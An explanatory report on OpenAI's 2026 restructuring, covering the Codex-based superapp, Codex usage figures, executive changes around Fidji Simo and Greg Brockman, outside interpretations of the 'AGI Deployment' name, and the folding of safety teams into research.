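OpenAI also found extra capacity in software. It had been dividing each request into a fixed number of pieces to spread the work across a chip. According to OpenAI, Codex analyzed several weeks of real traffic and wrote better rules for dividing requests, which raised token generation speed by more than 20 percent. If the new rules applied to only a tenth of the company's chips, they would have added about 2 percent to its capacity, roughly twice what Sora's clips probably used.

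Neither source of capacity ended the shortage. Brockman told Kantrowitz on the day of the release that people trying to use agents were already hitting usage limits.

### The combined app

Some of the capacity was for the superapp, which did not yet exist. When Altman's memo became known, The Decoder reported that the app might be built on Spud.

Alex Heath was on his way to interview the leaders of the Codex team when he heard that OpenAI was closing Sora. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told him that within six months AI would change the rest of office work as it had changed programming. Sottiaux said he no longer wrote code himself but got more of it done than ever. *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI therefore planned to build the superapp on Codex rather than ChatGPT. Alexander Embiricos, who led the product side, wanted to bring the agent to ChatGPT's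 900 million users with "no modes" to choose between.

Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI would ship the plan in pieces "over the next couple of months", beginning with a version of the Codex app that suited people who don't program. He admitted that setting up the app at the time could produce errors only a developer would know how to fix. The first large piece came on 16 April, when an update let Codex operate other programs in the background while its user kept working. Ars Technica's *New Codex features include the ability to use your computer* (2026) described the update as groundwork for the superapp. In early June OpenAI said the merger was still some weeks away, according to Chang (2026) in *OpenAI to roll Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas into desktop superapp within weeks*.

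OpenAI released the combined program on 9 July, fourteen weeks after Brockman's interview. It did not use the word "superapp" for it in the announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), but Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* (2026) recognized it as the program OpenAI had been promising. It had three main parts:

- Chat, the familiar chatbot.
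- ChatGPT Work, a new agent for office tasks, which can spend hours on a project and produce documents, spreadsheets or small websites.
- Codex, still aimed mainly at programmers.

A built-in browser replaced Atlas, which OpenAI planned to shut down on 9 August, ten months after launching it. The new browser could log into accounts and download files, and a second browser on OpenAI's servers let agents continue a task remotely, according to *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026).

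According to the installation instructions, updating the Codex app turned it into the new ChatGPT app, and OpenAI renamed the old ChatGPT program "ChatGPT Classic".

By December 2026, OpenAI had shipped the single program it promised in March, but it had not achieved Embiricos's goal of "no modes", since users still had to choose between Chat, Work and Codex. At first, agent conversations started on the web did not appear in the desktop program, and Willison (2026) called OpenAI's attempt to clarify the arrangement unsuccessful. OpenAI later made those conversations appear on every device, but its help page describes Codex as a separate view with a separate history. In September, OpenAI added agents that take on continuing responsibilities, one of more than 20 announcements listed in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

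The program launched with GPT-5.6 rather than a model named Spud. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, after the Trump administration had delayed it. GPT-5.6 may come from the same base model, as Brockman's account of how OpenAI uses a new base would suggest, but OpenAI did not mention its origin in the launch announcement. GPT-5.5 powered Codex during the three months OpenAI spent turning Codex into a general tool.

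### Did more people use Codex?

Growth in Codex use is the easiest to check, because OpenAI announced each new record. The starting point of 1.6 million weekly users comes from Fortune (2026). Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users* gives the April figures, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) gives the June figure. The later, combined figures come from three Chinese reports: 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) and 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

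| Date in 2026 | Active users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | 1.6 million a week | Codex |
| Early April | 3 million a week | Codex |
| 21 April | 4 million a week | Codex |
| 2 June | More than 5 million a week | Codex |
| 9 July | More than 5 million a week | Codex |
| 16 July | 9 million, period not stated | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| Late September | More than 35 million a week | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
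| Mid-October | More than 40 million a week | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

Codex gained its fourth million users in the two weeks before GPT-5.5 came out. The fifth million took up to six weeks, and OpenAI was still reporting "more than 5 million" in July. The release of Spud therefore did not speed up user growth, which may have slowed. Neither Spud nor Sora's processors contributed to the earlier rise.

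Use jumped again with GPT-5.6 and the combined app. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* reports that Altman said use of OpenAI's agents had grown 2.5 times in a week, and that traffic in the first 48 hours was about double the previous peak. The surge strained the company's systems. Its engineers adjusted the software to get about 10 percent more capacity for each subscriber, and Altman warned of disruptions. Yet OpenAI also suspended its five-hour usage limits and repeatedly reset people's allowances, which encouraged them to use still more. 字母榜 compared this to a continuous sale of computing power.

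字母榜 also questioned the figures. After OpenAI combined Codex and ChatGPT Work in one program, it counted their users together, and in July it did not explain what counted as active use. Some of the new users were probably ChatGPT customers who had clicked a new option. The combined total therefore can't be compared with the earlier counts of people who had chosen to install a coding tool. Even 35 million was about 3 percent of the 1.2 billion people who used OpenAI's products each week in September.

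### Did the model "accelerate the economy"?

Altman's most ambitious claim for Spud was that the team believed it "can really accelerate the economy". The claim, as reported, included no date or number, so it would be hard to disprove. A good test would be for a company to give GPT-5.5 to a randomly chosen half of its staff and compare how much acceptable work each half completed, which would provide stronger evidence than OpenAI has published.

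*The Shift to Agentic AI*, a paper by Johnston, Holtz and other economists at OpenAI and several universities, reports that the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Inside OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June as in the previous November, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many.

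All of these figures measure use, not how much work was completed or how well. A lawyer who generates 13 times as many tokens has not necessarily done 13 times as much legal work. Johnston and colleagues discuss what the pattern could mean for productivity but do not claim to have measured productivity. GPT-5.5 was available for only the last ten weeks of the period, and the growth had started long before. Most of the economists were OpenAI employees, the others were its paid contractors, and the company's chief financial officer was among the paper's reviewers.

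OpenAI's own examples come closer to measuring productivity. Its finance team used Codex to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. One employee saved five to ten hours a week on business reports. In Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, conducted on the day of the release, Brockman said that people reported working two to three times faster. He added that they were also "working harder than ever", which would raise output by itself. The examples are believable, but OpenAI chose them, and they leave out the cases where checking an agent's work took longer than doing the work.

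GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, gives only mild support. The Decoder concluded that if the test measures what it is supposed to, GPT-5.5 might not be a major advance for everyday tasks. But GDPval consists of well-defined tasks, and GPT-5.4 already matched or beat professionals on most of them, so the main obstacle to wider use may have been vague instructions and long jobs that involve several programs. OpenAI said GPT-5.5 had improved in those areas.

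Revenue and customer figures do not settle the matter either. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog and a weak source, gives OpenAI's first-quarter revenue as $5.7 billion and names Codex as one reason for it, but that quarter ended three weeks before GPT-5.5 came out. ChatGPT's 9 million paying business users at the time of the release also reflect earlier models. By late September, 2.5 million businesses were using OpenAI's products, but they had newer models to choose from by then.

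Economists are unlikely to get a clearer answer from national statistics. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest model for eleven weeks, in a spring when Anthropic and Google were also selling capable agents. GPT-5.6 replaced it in July, followed by GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If AI did speed up the economy in 2026, economists would find it very hard to separate Spud's share from that of the models released before and after it.

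## What became of the AGI Deployment organization

Fidji Simo ran OpenAI's product and business organization under its new name for ten days. On 3 April 2026, with Spud unreleased and the Sora app still online, she told staff she was going on medical leave. She never returned to the job, and most of it eventually went to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

### Simo's leave in April

Simo expected to be away for "several weeks". In the note to employees that Axios quoted, she said she had relapsed with postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a chronic condition she had spoken about publicly before joining OpenAI. Since then, she had put off medical tests and new therapies to avoid missing work, and had "pushed a little too far".

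Four people took over her duties. Axios reported that Brockman took charge of products, while finance chief Sarah Friar, sales chief Denise Dresser and strategy chief Jason Kwon divided business and operations. Dresser, who had run the messaging company Slack, also took on most of the work Brad Lightcap gave up when he stopped being chief operating officer. Kate Rouch, the head of marketing, stepped down to focus on her recovery from cancer. Gary Briggs, a former marketing chief at Meta, filled in while he looked for a permanent successor.

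No report mentions an acting CEO of AGI Deployment. Each part of the organization now had its own head, and apparently only Altman oversaw them all.

Reuters reported that Brockman had already been overseeing the product overhaul on a temporary basis since mid-March. Simo's leave temporarily extended Brockman's authority to everything the product teams did.

### Brockman's official appointment in May

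The temporary arrangement lasted six weeks. On Friday 15 May, OpenAI made Brockman the official head of all its products, according to The Verge's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* (2026). Brockman wrote to staff that the year's product strategy was to go all-in on agents, so OpenAI would "invest in a single agentic platform". The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* quotes the same memo as saying that the company was consolidating its work "with maximum focus toward the agentic future". He wanted to win both consumers and businesses, and the shared agent software he had described to Kantrowitz in April was meant to serve both.

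The new structure had four parts, all under Brockman. Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product*, a digest of press reports, lists them most completely:

- Core product and platform, under Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex. This team combined ChatGPT, Codex and the API.
- Enterprise, under Nick Turley, who had been running ChatGPT.
- Consumer, under Ashley Alexander, who had been in charge of health products.
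- Infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth, under Vijaye Raji, whom OpenAI had hired in 2025 as technology chief of Applications.

Sottiaux's team would build the shared product, and Turley and Alexander would adapt it for different customers. Responsibility for the core of ChatGPT passed from Turley to Sottiaux, the engineer who had built Codex, which fit the earlier plan to base the superapp on Codex.

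The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* argues that the old arrangement had made the three products compete inside the company for compute, engineers and attention. Combining them made one manager responsible for settling those disputes but did not increase the supply of chips. The article also cites outside pressure from Google's Gemini, whose share of web traffic to AI services had grown from 5.7 to 21.5 percent over the previous twelve months, while ChatGPT's had fallen from 86.7 to 64.5 percent.

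OpenAI told reporters that Simo had worked with Brockman on these changes and would be coming back, but it gave no date. The Next Web describes Brockman's control of product strategy as permanent. If that was right, Simo could have returned to run only the business side, or she could have resumed her old job with Brockman, the company's president, reporting to her on products. OpenAI did not say which it intended.

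### Simo's departure in July

On 9 July, the day OpenAI released the combined app, Simo announced that she was leaving her post but would stay on as a part-time adviser. She said that her leave had not gone as she had hoped and that her recovery would be longer and more complicated than she had expected. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she attributed this to a severe worsening of POTS.

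Simo's memo to staff, which Bloomberg saw, divided her responsibilities among Brockman, Friar and Kwon. OpenAI did not plan to hire a replacement, according to a CNBC report summarized in PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). CNBC's unnamed sources also described Brockman as the company's new second-in-command.

Simo's illness explains why the post fell vacant, but OpenAI chose not to fill it. By July, Brockman had been running products for three months and had just shipped the largest of them, so the company had a working alternative. In September he gave a more general explanation in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the right team for one phase is sometimes the wrong one for the next, and that he had spent much of the year building a new leadership group. He also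 admitted that OpenAI had carried "a lot of management debt" a couple of years earlier. He did not mention Simo, so the interview is at best indirect evidence about her post.

Simo may have kept more influence than her new title implied. In mid-August the Financial Times reported, citing two people close to OpenAI, that she was still active behind the scenes and spoke with employees almost every day, according to 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. One person familiar with the company's internal politics said that she was still pulling the strings. OpenAI replied that she was carrying out her advisory role as planned. An adviser might well speak with employees that often, and the person who said she was pulling the strings also described executives competing fiercely for Altman's attention, so that remark may reflect a rivalry. Nobody in the report claimed that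 she still had formal authority over a team.

### Lightcap and Dresser leave in August

The leadership of the business side changed again within five weeks. Lightcap announced in the second week of August that he was leaving OpenAI, and Dresser's departure after eight months as chief revenue officer became public days later. Dali Rajic, formerly president and chief operating officer of the cloud-security company Wiz, took over the sales organization (Lazarus, 2026, *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures*).

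Lightcap's exit mattered less for daily operations because he had handed most of that work to Dresser in April. After Dresser left, only Friar and Kwon remained in place from the April trio.

Dresser's departure also showed how far Brockman's authority now reached. He called her to tell her that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. The press release about her departure quoted him and not Altman, Parekh noted in a summary of The Verge's reporting. According to the same summary, a further reorganization aimed at revenue had given Brockman the whole "scaling" arm, which covered nearly all of the commercial operation.

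The term "scaling" is confusing because The Information had used it in March for the organization, already under Brockman, that took in the security team. OpenAI may have enlarged that organization or reused its name. Parekh's description could be consistent with the three-way division in Simo's July memo, although the two seem to conflict. Finance, legal work and government relations are not usually considered commercial operations, so Friar and Kwon could have kept their responsibilities while Brockman took sales.

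According to the Financial Times report, OpenAI had by then gone through nearly six reorganizations in 2026, and the constant change frustrated some employees. The company said the recent departures were part of simplifying its organization before a stock market listing, and that it was moving unusually fast and was not afraid to change its structure. Brockman told CNBC that there was continuity in what mattered: "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant". The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, a podcast episode description, says that all of the changes seemed to concentrate power under Brockman.

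### Whether OpenAI still uses the name

It is unclear whether "AGI Deployment" still existed in any form in December 2026. Simo's title had probably lapsed, since OpenAI had divided her duties and did not plan to appoint a successor.

Simo used the name "AGI Deployment" herself in her April message, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) shortened her title to "AGI CEO". The Next Web and The Decoder were still calling her CEO of AGI deployment in May. However, the name does not appear in the published quotations from Brockman's May memo or in the descriptions of his four new product groups.

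By July, journalists no longer agreed on Simo's title. Reuters called her the AGI deployment chief, but Stanciuc called her chief of applications, and PYMNTS, following CNBC, wrote "CEO of Applications", the title she had held until March. In August, Lazarus returned to "CEO of AGI deployment", in quotation marks, though Simo had already left the job. Reporters probably found the older title clearer, since it had been in use for ten months before the change and describes what Simo did, but OpenAI may also have gone back to the older name.

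Later reports on Brockman, Rajic and the people running OpenAI's computing do not connect any of them with AGI Deployment. There is also no report of OpenAI retiring the name. The company may have dropped it without an announcement, or may still use it in internal charts or job postings.

OpenAI executives kept using the term "AGI" after the title disappeared, and increasingly applied it to the product. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI did not want separate consumer and business efforts and would build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack". Sottiaux made a similar forecast in an interview described in 许's *OpenAI高管预判：Codex与ChatGPT终将“消失”，未来将只留一个“个人AGI”*. He expected "ChatGPT" and "Codex" to fade as separate ideas and leave a "personal AGI" that knows its user over a long period. A programmer would see a development environment and a salesperson would see email and customer data, but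 both would be using the same AI. He put the number of Codex users at about 20 million, which suggests that he was speaking between mid-July and late September.

### The structure in March and in late 2026

The table compares the organization just after Altman's March memo with the last reported arrangement for each area.

| Area | Late March 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Simo, as CEO of AGI Deployment, with Brockman temporarily overseeing the overhaul | Brockman, as president |
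| ChatGPT, Codex and the API | Separate products, with a plan for a combined app | One core team, which OpenAI placed under Sottiaux in May |
| Sales | Dresser, in Simo's organization | Rajic, with Brockman over the commercial operation |
| Other business functions | Simo | Divided, with Friar and Kwon taking part of her duties |
| Safety | Newly moved into research, under Mark Chen | No reported change for Chen, but OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July |
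| Computing and data centers | Brockman, with more of Altman's time | Uday Ruddarraju in charge of both compute and infrastructure from October |

OpenAI kept the single product line. It merged the teams in May and the desktop apps in July, and in October 机器之心 ran a headline about Codex having "swallowed" ChatGPT. Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether OpenAI was "shipping the internal org chart", or giving customers a product shaped by its own departments. Brockman answered that the whole industry was moving from chat to agents and that OpenAI had to bring a billion users along. The criticism has some force, since those users had not asked for a program built on a coding tool, but it is also evidence that the company had carried out the March plan thoroughly.

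OpenAI also kept its focus on agents. At its developer conference in September, it opened ChatGPT as a "shared surface" where people and agents work together and outside developers can launch their own services. It also continued to emphasize business customers, as Simo had urged in March. Parekh noted that Friar told investors in August that business customers had become a larger part of the company than consumers. In March, OpenAI had not expected the two to be equal until the end of the year.

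OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team at the end of July, and senior staff moved into existing teams and took responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, 凤凰网科技 reported. The preparedness team had assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause severe or catastrophic harm and had worked on ways to reduce the danger. The reorganization resembles the March decision to place safety work inside research, though 凤凰网科技 does not link the two.

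Ruddarraju ran infrastructure at Elon Musk's xAI before joining OpenAI in 2025. According to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026), he replaced Sachin Katti, who had reportedly led the Stargate data center program since March. Brockman still had overall responsibility for infrastructure in May, and it is unclear whether Ruddarraju reports to him.

The post of separate chief executive for products did not last. Altman had created it in 2025 because he doubted that he could run several companies at once, and after Simo left, someone else still ran the products while he remained chief executive. But Simo had come from outside to lead one large division, while Brockman was a co-founder who, by the summer, combined Simo's product role with most of the commercial side and reported only to Altman.

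Brockman's responsibilities in December went beyond products. On 3 December he sent staff a memo making "time-discounted revenue" OpenAI's most important measure, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's account. Discounting means money expected later counts for less than money expected soon. He told employees to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it and to plan about six months ahead, because "two years is an eternity in AI". He made exceptions for some long-term work, such as AI drug development, and for staying at the frontier of reasoning models. He described weekly users, the figure OpenAI had publicized most often for ChatGPT and Codex, as a "proxy metric" that still needed a second step to become revenue.

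## How observers interpreted the reorganization

Most outside commentary on Altman's March memo was about the end of Sora. The established press barely discussed the name "AGI Deployment". In the long passages that Parekh quotes, The Information gave it one sentence with a short definition of AGI. Field, writing in The Verge, used Simo's new title only to introduce a quotation, and Axios still called her "CEO of applications" the day after the memo. PetaPixel's columnist complained that "Spud already sounds stupid" but ignored the name "AGI Deployment".

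Some of the longer discussions came from weak sources. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Renames Product Org to 'AGI Deployment'*, saw a "confident, aggressive push" toward AGI, but the article is labeled "AI-Generated" and relies on a social media post about someone else's report. *Did OpenAI Build AGI?*, on the blog of the software company MindStudio, called the name "a deliberate statement" but wrote that Altman had confirmed it in 2025, although the renaming took place in March 2026.

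Observers understandably paid more attention to Sora than to the new name. Sora had users, a famous partner and costs that people could debate, while the renaming changed nothing visible outside OpenAI.

### Did the name mean that AGI was near?

The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to March 25, 2026* (2026) opened with "The Singularity is being reorganized for maximum velocity," referring to the hypothetical point at which AI improves too fast for people to follow. It treated the closure of Sora, the renaming and the transfer of the safety team as OpenAI clearing the way for Spud. The piece was partly a joke, since it ended by offering vaping squirrels as further evidence, but the underlying argument is reasonable. Altman knew more about Spud than any outsider did, and he put "AGI" into the name of the group that would release it in the same message that praised the model.

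The AI Daily Brief's *Work AGI is the Only AGI that Matters* (2026) interpreted the same remarks more cautiously. It said that OpenAI had avoided extravagant promises since the disappointing launch of GPT-5, and read the line about the economy as partly an effort to rally employees during a difficult change. To explain the name, it observed that AI systems already do almost any single, well-defined task very well but fail at long chains of tasks when given little human supervision. It defined "Work AGI" as a system that could handle those chains in a paid job, and concluded that this was now the only kind of AGI the leading companies cared about.

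That explanation fits the program Simo's organization was building for coding and office work. But it is an inference from the timing of the announcements, and the newsletter quotes nobody at OpenAI who used the word that way.

The newsletter also credits the renaming with starting a new debate about the meaning of AGI, but the articles and posts it lists are mostly about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had just told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Huang meant that an AI agent might create a novelty app that a few billion people would use for a short time. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, replied that current AI was impressive and general but still worse than most people at some mental tasks. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, suggested that everyone accept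 the economist Tyler Cowen's view that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had been AGI, and move on. By that standard, "AGI Deployment" would describe what OpenAI's product teams had been doing for about a year.

Alberto Romero (2026) doubted that AGI was close. "Is this how a near-AGI company behaves", he asked in *Weekly Top Picks #117* on 27 March, "by pivoting the entire company a 180-degree turn?" A company that expected to have AGI within months would have little reason to chase a competitor's programming tool. But coding agents can also speed up AI research, and Altman said soon afterward that he wanted the capacity for "automated researchers". A company could therefore make the same change because it thought AGI was near.

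The April amendment to the Microsoft contract slightly supports the doubters. OpenAI gave up the AGI clause, which Willison (2026) described as dead, and with it a way out of its revenue-share payments. That would have been an expensive concession if OpenAI had expected to reach AGI soon, though it won other terms in return and may have thought the deal worthwhile anyway.

Spud became GPT-5.5, a solid improvement that nobody at OpenAI presented as AGI. But when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Commentators who thought in March that AGI was close may have been roughly right about the timing, depending on how AGI is defined. The new name was still poor evidence that AGI was close, because the renamed organization kept selling the same products.

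### A race to catch Anthropic

The most common explanation for the transfer of computing capacity was that OpenAI needed it to compete with Anthropic. Heath wrote on 25 March that OpenAI's employees were under "tremendous pressure" to catch up in coding and in making coding agents usable by non-engineers, as Anthropic had done with Claude Cowork. The Information reported that employees had complained that Sora was draining computing resources while OpenAI was competing with Anthropic and Google.

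Market data supported this interpretation, though each source has a weakness. Romero cited figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that gave Anthropic 40 percent of the business market and OpenAI 27 percent. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, also found Anthropic gaining quickly among its customers. According to the newsletter of the technology analyst Evans (2026), who had also wondered about the sample size, OpenAI objected that the sample was too small and compared the method to estimating the world lemon market from a child's lemonade stand. Simo's description of Anthropic's success as a "wake-up call" may be better evidence than either, although she was asking employees to give up their projects and so had some reason to make the threat sound serious.

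*Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of American press reports, also attributes OpenAI's move toward coding tools to ChatGPT's slower growth at the end of 2025 and the company's failure to meet its internal revenue targets. If that is right, OpenAI would have needed a new source of growth even if Anthropic had been doing badly.

Sora was also struggling in its own market. Trevor Harries-Jones, a board member of the Render Network Foundation, whose platform lets people compare AI-generated video, told Field that the business had "little to no moat" because users could switch easily. He could not name a use for which Sora was the best choice. The research firm Sensor Tower put worldwide downloads at 6.1 million in November and 1.4 million in February, which is higher than Asplund's estimates but shows a similar decline. Sensor Tower's Seema Shah found the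 decline striking because OpenAI was expanding the app into new countries at the time.

Sora's weakness as a product would explain why OpenAI closed it, but not why the company wanted the chips for agents and business software. Competition with Anthropic better explains that choice, and OpenAI's decision to rebuild its main product around Codex over the following months supports this explanation. OpenAI had not clearly overtaken Anthropic by the summer. GPT-5.5's programming results against Claude Opus 4.7 were mixed, and in July Сизов still described OpenAI as behind in coding tools.

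eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More* went further and argued that the closure proved Anthropic right to have concentrated its computing on text and code. That may be true only of companies that rent their chips. Parekh noted that Meta and Google were staying in AI video and that Google had cheaper computing, because it designs its own processors.

### Tidying up before a stock market listing

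Axios wrote that OpenAI's "flashier, energy-hungry, unprofitable offerings" were bound to be the first to go ahead of an initial public offering, and that closing Sora removed a whole category of copyright and safety risk. The newsletter writer Oswarld called it "textbook portfolio rationalization", in which a company preparing to sell shares drops products with unclear profits and concentrates on its main sources of revenue. Field thought OpenAI had gone from investing aggressively to "aggressively attempting to appease the company's own investors".

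The timing fits this explanation well. The AI Daily Brief reported that in the same week CNBC obtained an OpenAI document that resembled a prospectus and warned of the company's dependence on Microsoft for money and computing. OpenAI said the document was a standard disclosure for private fundraising. SpaceX, which by then included Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was about to file for a listing that might raise $75 billion, so OpenAI had reason to worry about who would reach investors first.

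But a listing does not explain OpenAI's choice of projects very well. Nine days after the memo, OpenAI announced the purchase of a talk show, which did not simplify the company. It also kept its hardware project and its advertising business. It moved further into agents, and Axios warned in the same article that software acting on a customer's behalf would raise legal questions that no court had settled. Reducing legal risk was therefore probably not OpenAI's main reason for replacing videos with agents.

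Altman and Brockman attributed the decision to the shortage of chips and did not mention a possible stock market listing as a motive. They would probably have avoided the subject even if it had mattered. According to The Decoder, WIRED reported in May that OpenAI wanted to simplify its product range before a possible listing. OpenAI had filed confidentially by July, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, and the listing was still planned in early December. The prospect of selling shares probably made the cuts more urgent, but OpenAI would have needed chips for Codex even without a listing.

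### Was OpenAI short of money?

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of the AI industry, gave the harshest account in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At that week. Zitron called Sora 2 "an act of desperation", a marketing campaign for a tool that most of the press had been too ready to believe in. The larger complaint was about deals. Disney's $1 billion had never arrived, and Zitron put it in a series of announcements that had produced little or nothing:

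- Nvidia's planned investment of $100 billion, which had remained a letter of intent.
- A letter of intent with the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung for 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month.
- An agreement with AMD, whose sales forecasts did not seem to include the gigawatt of chips it was supposed to deliver in 2026.
- A plan with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of custom processors by the end of 2029, also with no visible effect on forecasts.

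Zitron was right about Disney. The investment's absence from Disney's annual report is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company's 2025 financial year ended before the December agreement and the report could not have recorded it. The point about forecasts is stronger, since a supplier expecting tens of billions of dollars in new sales would normally tell its shareholders. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, maintained that deliveries would start on schedule in the second half of the year.

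Others made a milder version of the argument. The Week said OpenAI was entering "a new austerity era". Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* rejected both copyright and "focus" as explanations and argued that Sora could never have made a profit. Fudan University's *After the Wave* (April 2026) blamed running costs, competition and changed priorities.

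OpenAI was planning for growth in March, not austerity. Two days before the memo, Evans summarized a Financial Times report that the company intended to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, hiring in every function. A week after the memo, it closed a $122 billion funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia. Nvidia's share was less than a third of the amount in the letter of intent, but it was a real commitment. The Journal reported that Sora was losing about $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is 0.3 percent of the money OpenAI had just raised. Even at Zitron's figure of $15 million a day, which is probably much too high for March, the annual cost would have been about 4.5 percent. Closing the app also saved little cash at first, because OpenAI still had to pay for the chips.

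The critics had a stronger case about how long the money would last. OpenAI's commitments far exceeded its revenue, and some of its investors were also financially stretched. SoftBank, which was putting another $30 billion into the company, was close to its borrowing limit, and its finance chief would not rule out exceeding it temporarily, according to a Financial Times report summarized by The AI Daily Brief. OpenAI later shelved two data center projects because money was hard to raise, but in August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus. In December Brockman made revenue the company's most important measure. OpenAI could afford Sora in March, but it increasingly had to justify each use of its chips by the revenue it would bring in.

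### Another change of direction

Evans published "OpenAI re-re-refocuses" on 22 March, two days before Altman's memo, in response to the reports about Simo's "side quests". It lists OpenAI's projects from the previous year, including two app platforms, a browser, a social video app, medical research and advertising. Evans argued that OpenAI started these projects because competitors can offer language models of about the same quality, which makes the models a commodity, and it wanted something more durable. Cutting the projects does not solve that problem. Evans wrote that it was still unclear what the right user experience was or "what OpenAI's competitive advantage could be".

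The Atlantic, which has a corporate partnership with OpenAI, made a similar complaint after the closure. It called Sora's closure the latest in "a long string of abrupt reversals". Stargate, the data center venture with Oracle and SoftBank, had stalled. Altman had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, then introduced it in early 2026. A feature for buying products inside ChatGPT, introduced in the fall, ended the day Sora closed.

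Some of these reversals were smaller than they appear in the list. OpenAI stopped handling payments itself, but Oswarld pointed out that Walmart now had its own app and checkout inside ChatGPT, and that other large retailers had connected their product data. OpenAI had given up one way of selling things but was still involved in shopping. Simo's argument that companies alternate between exploring and refocusing also applies here. If OpenAI had kept every experiment, the same critics could have accused it of being unable to choose.

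The AI Daily Brief quoted a more generous judgment of Sora's closure, that it was the first time OpenAI had publicly decided against "something it clearly wanted to do". It also asked when OpenAI would drop advertising too, comparing the $680 billion advertising market with the roughly $40 trillion of office work that AI might automate. OpenAI still had an executive in charge of advertising after its May reorganization.

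From March to December OpenAI kept to the same strategy, working on one combined product, on agents and on business customers. If Evans and The Atlantic were right, one would have expected another change within months. In *So Long to Sora*, Sharp and Thompson of the business newsletter Stratechery had already seen signs that the company was serious about the shift to business. Its management did keep changing, with nearly six reorganizations by August. Evans's question about competitive advantage is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's reply to investors in April was that it had more computing capacity than Anthropic, but that is an advantage only until others can rent or build as much.

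### Safety without the chief executive

Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams in the same message that added "AGI" to the product organization's name. eWeek wrote that the chief executive had delegated safety because "he's building data centers now". Commentators mostly mentioned the transfer in passing, and the March coverage includes little comment from named safety researchers. The fullest discussion came in July, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left.

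According to The Next Web, research chief Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Jain's predecessor, Heidecke, had reported to chief executive Altman before March and then came under Chen. Jain reported to Altman through Glaese and apparently Chen.

The article reports the objection of unnamed critics that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay or block a product. It also recounts a history that gives the objection some weight:

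- OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, in 2023 and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing capacity. The team lasted until May 2024, when both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.
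- OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months.

OpenAI created a group called AGI Deployment 17 months after losing one called AGI Readiness. It had also promised computing capacity for safety research, but none of the March reports mentions such research. They list Spud, agents and business products as the uses for Sora's chips.

Chen responded for OpenAI in a July statement to WIRED, arguing that safety work should be part of developing the most advanced models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He added in a memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Bloomberg had reported the same aim of integration in March. A separate team that sees a model only when it is almost finished may find problems too late to fix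 them easily. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, had defended a similar change in 2024, when OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organization.

Chen's remark about shorter intervals also supports his critics' argument. If models come out six weeks apart, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did, a manager responsible for both research and safety has to choose more often between meeting a deadline and testing for longer.

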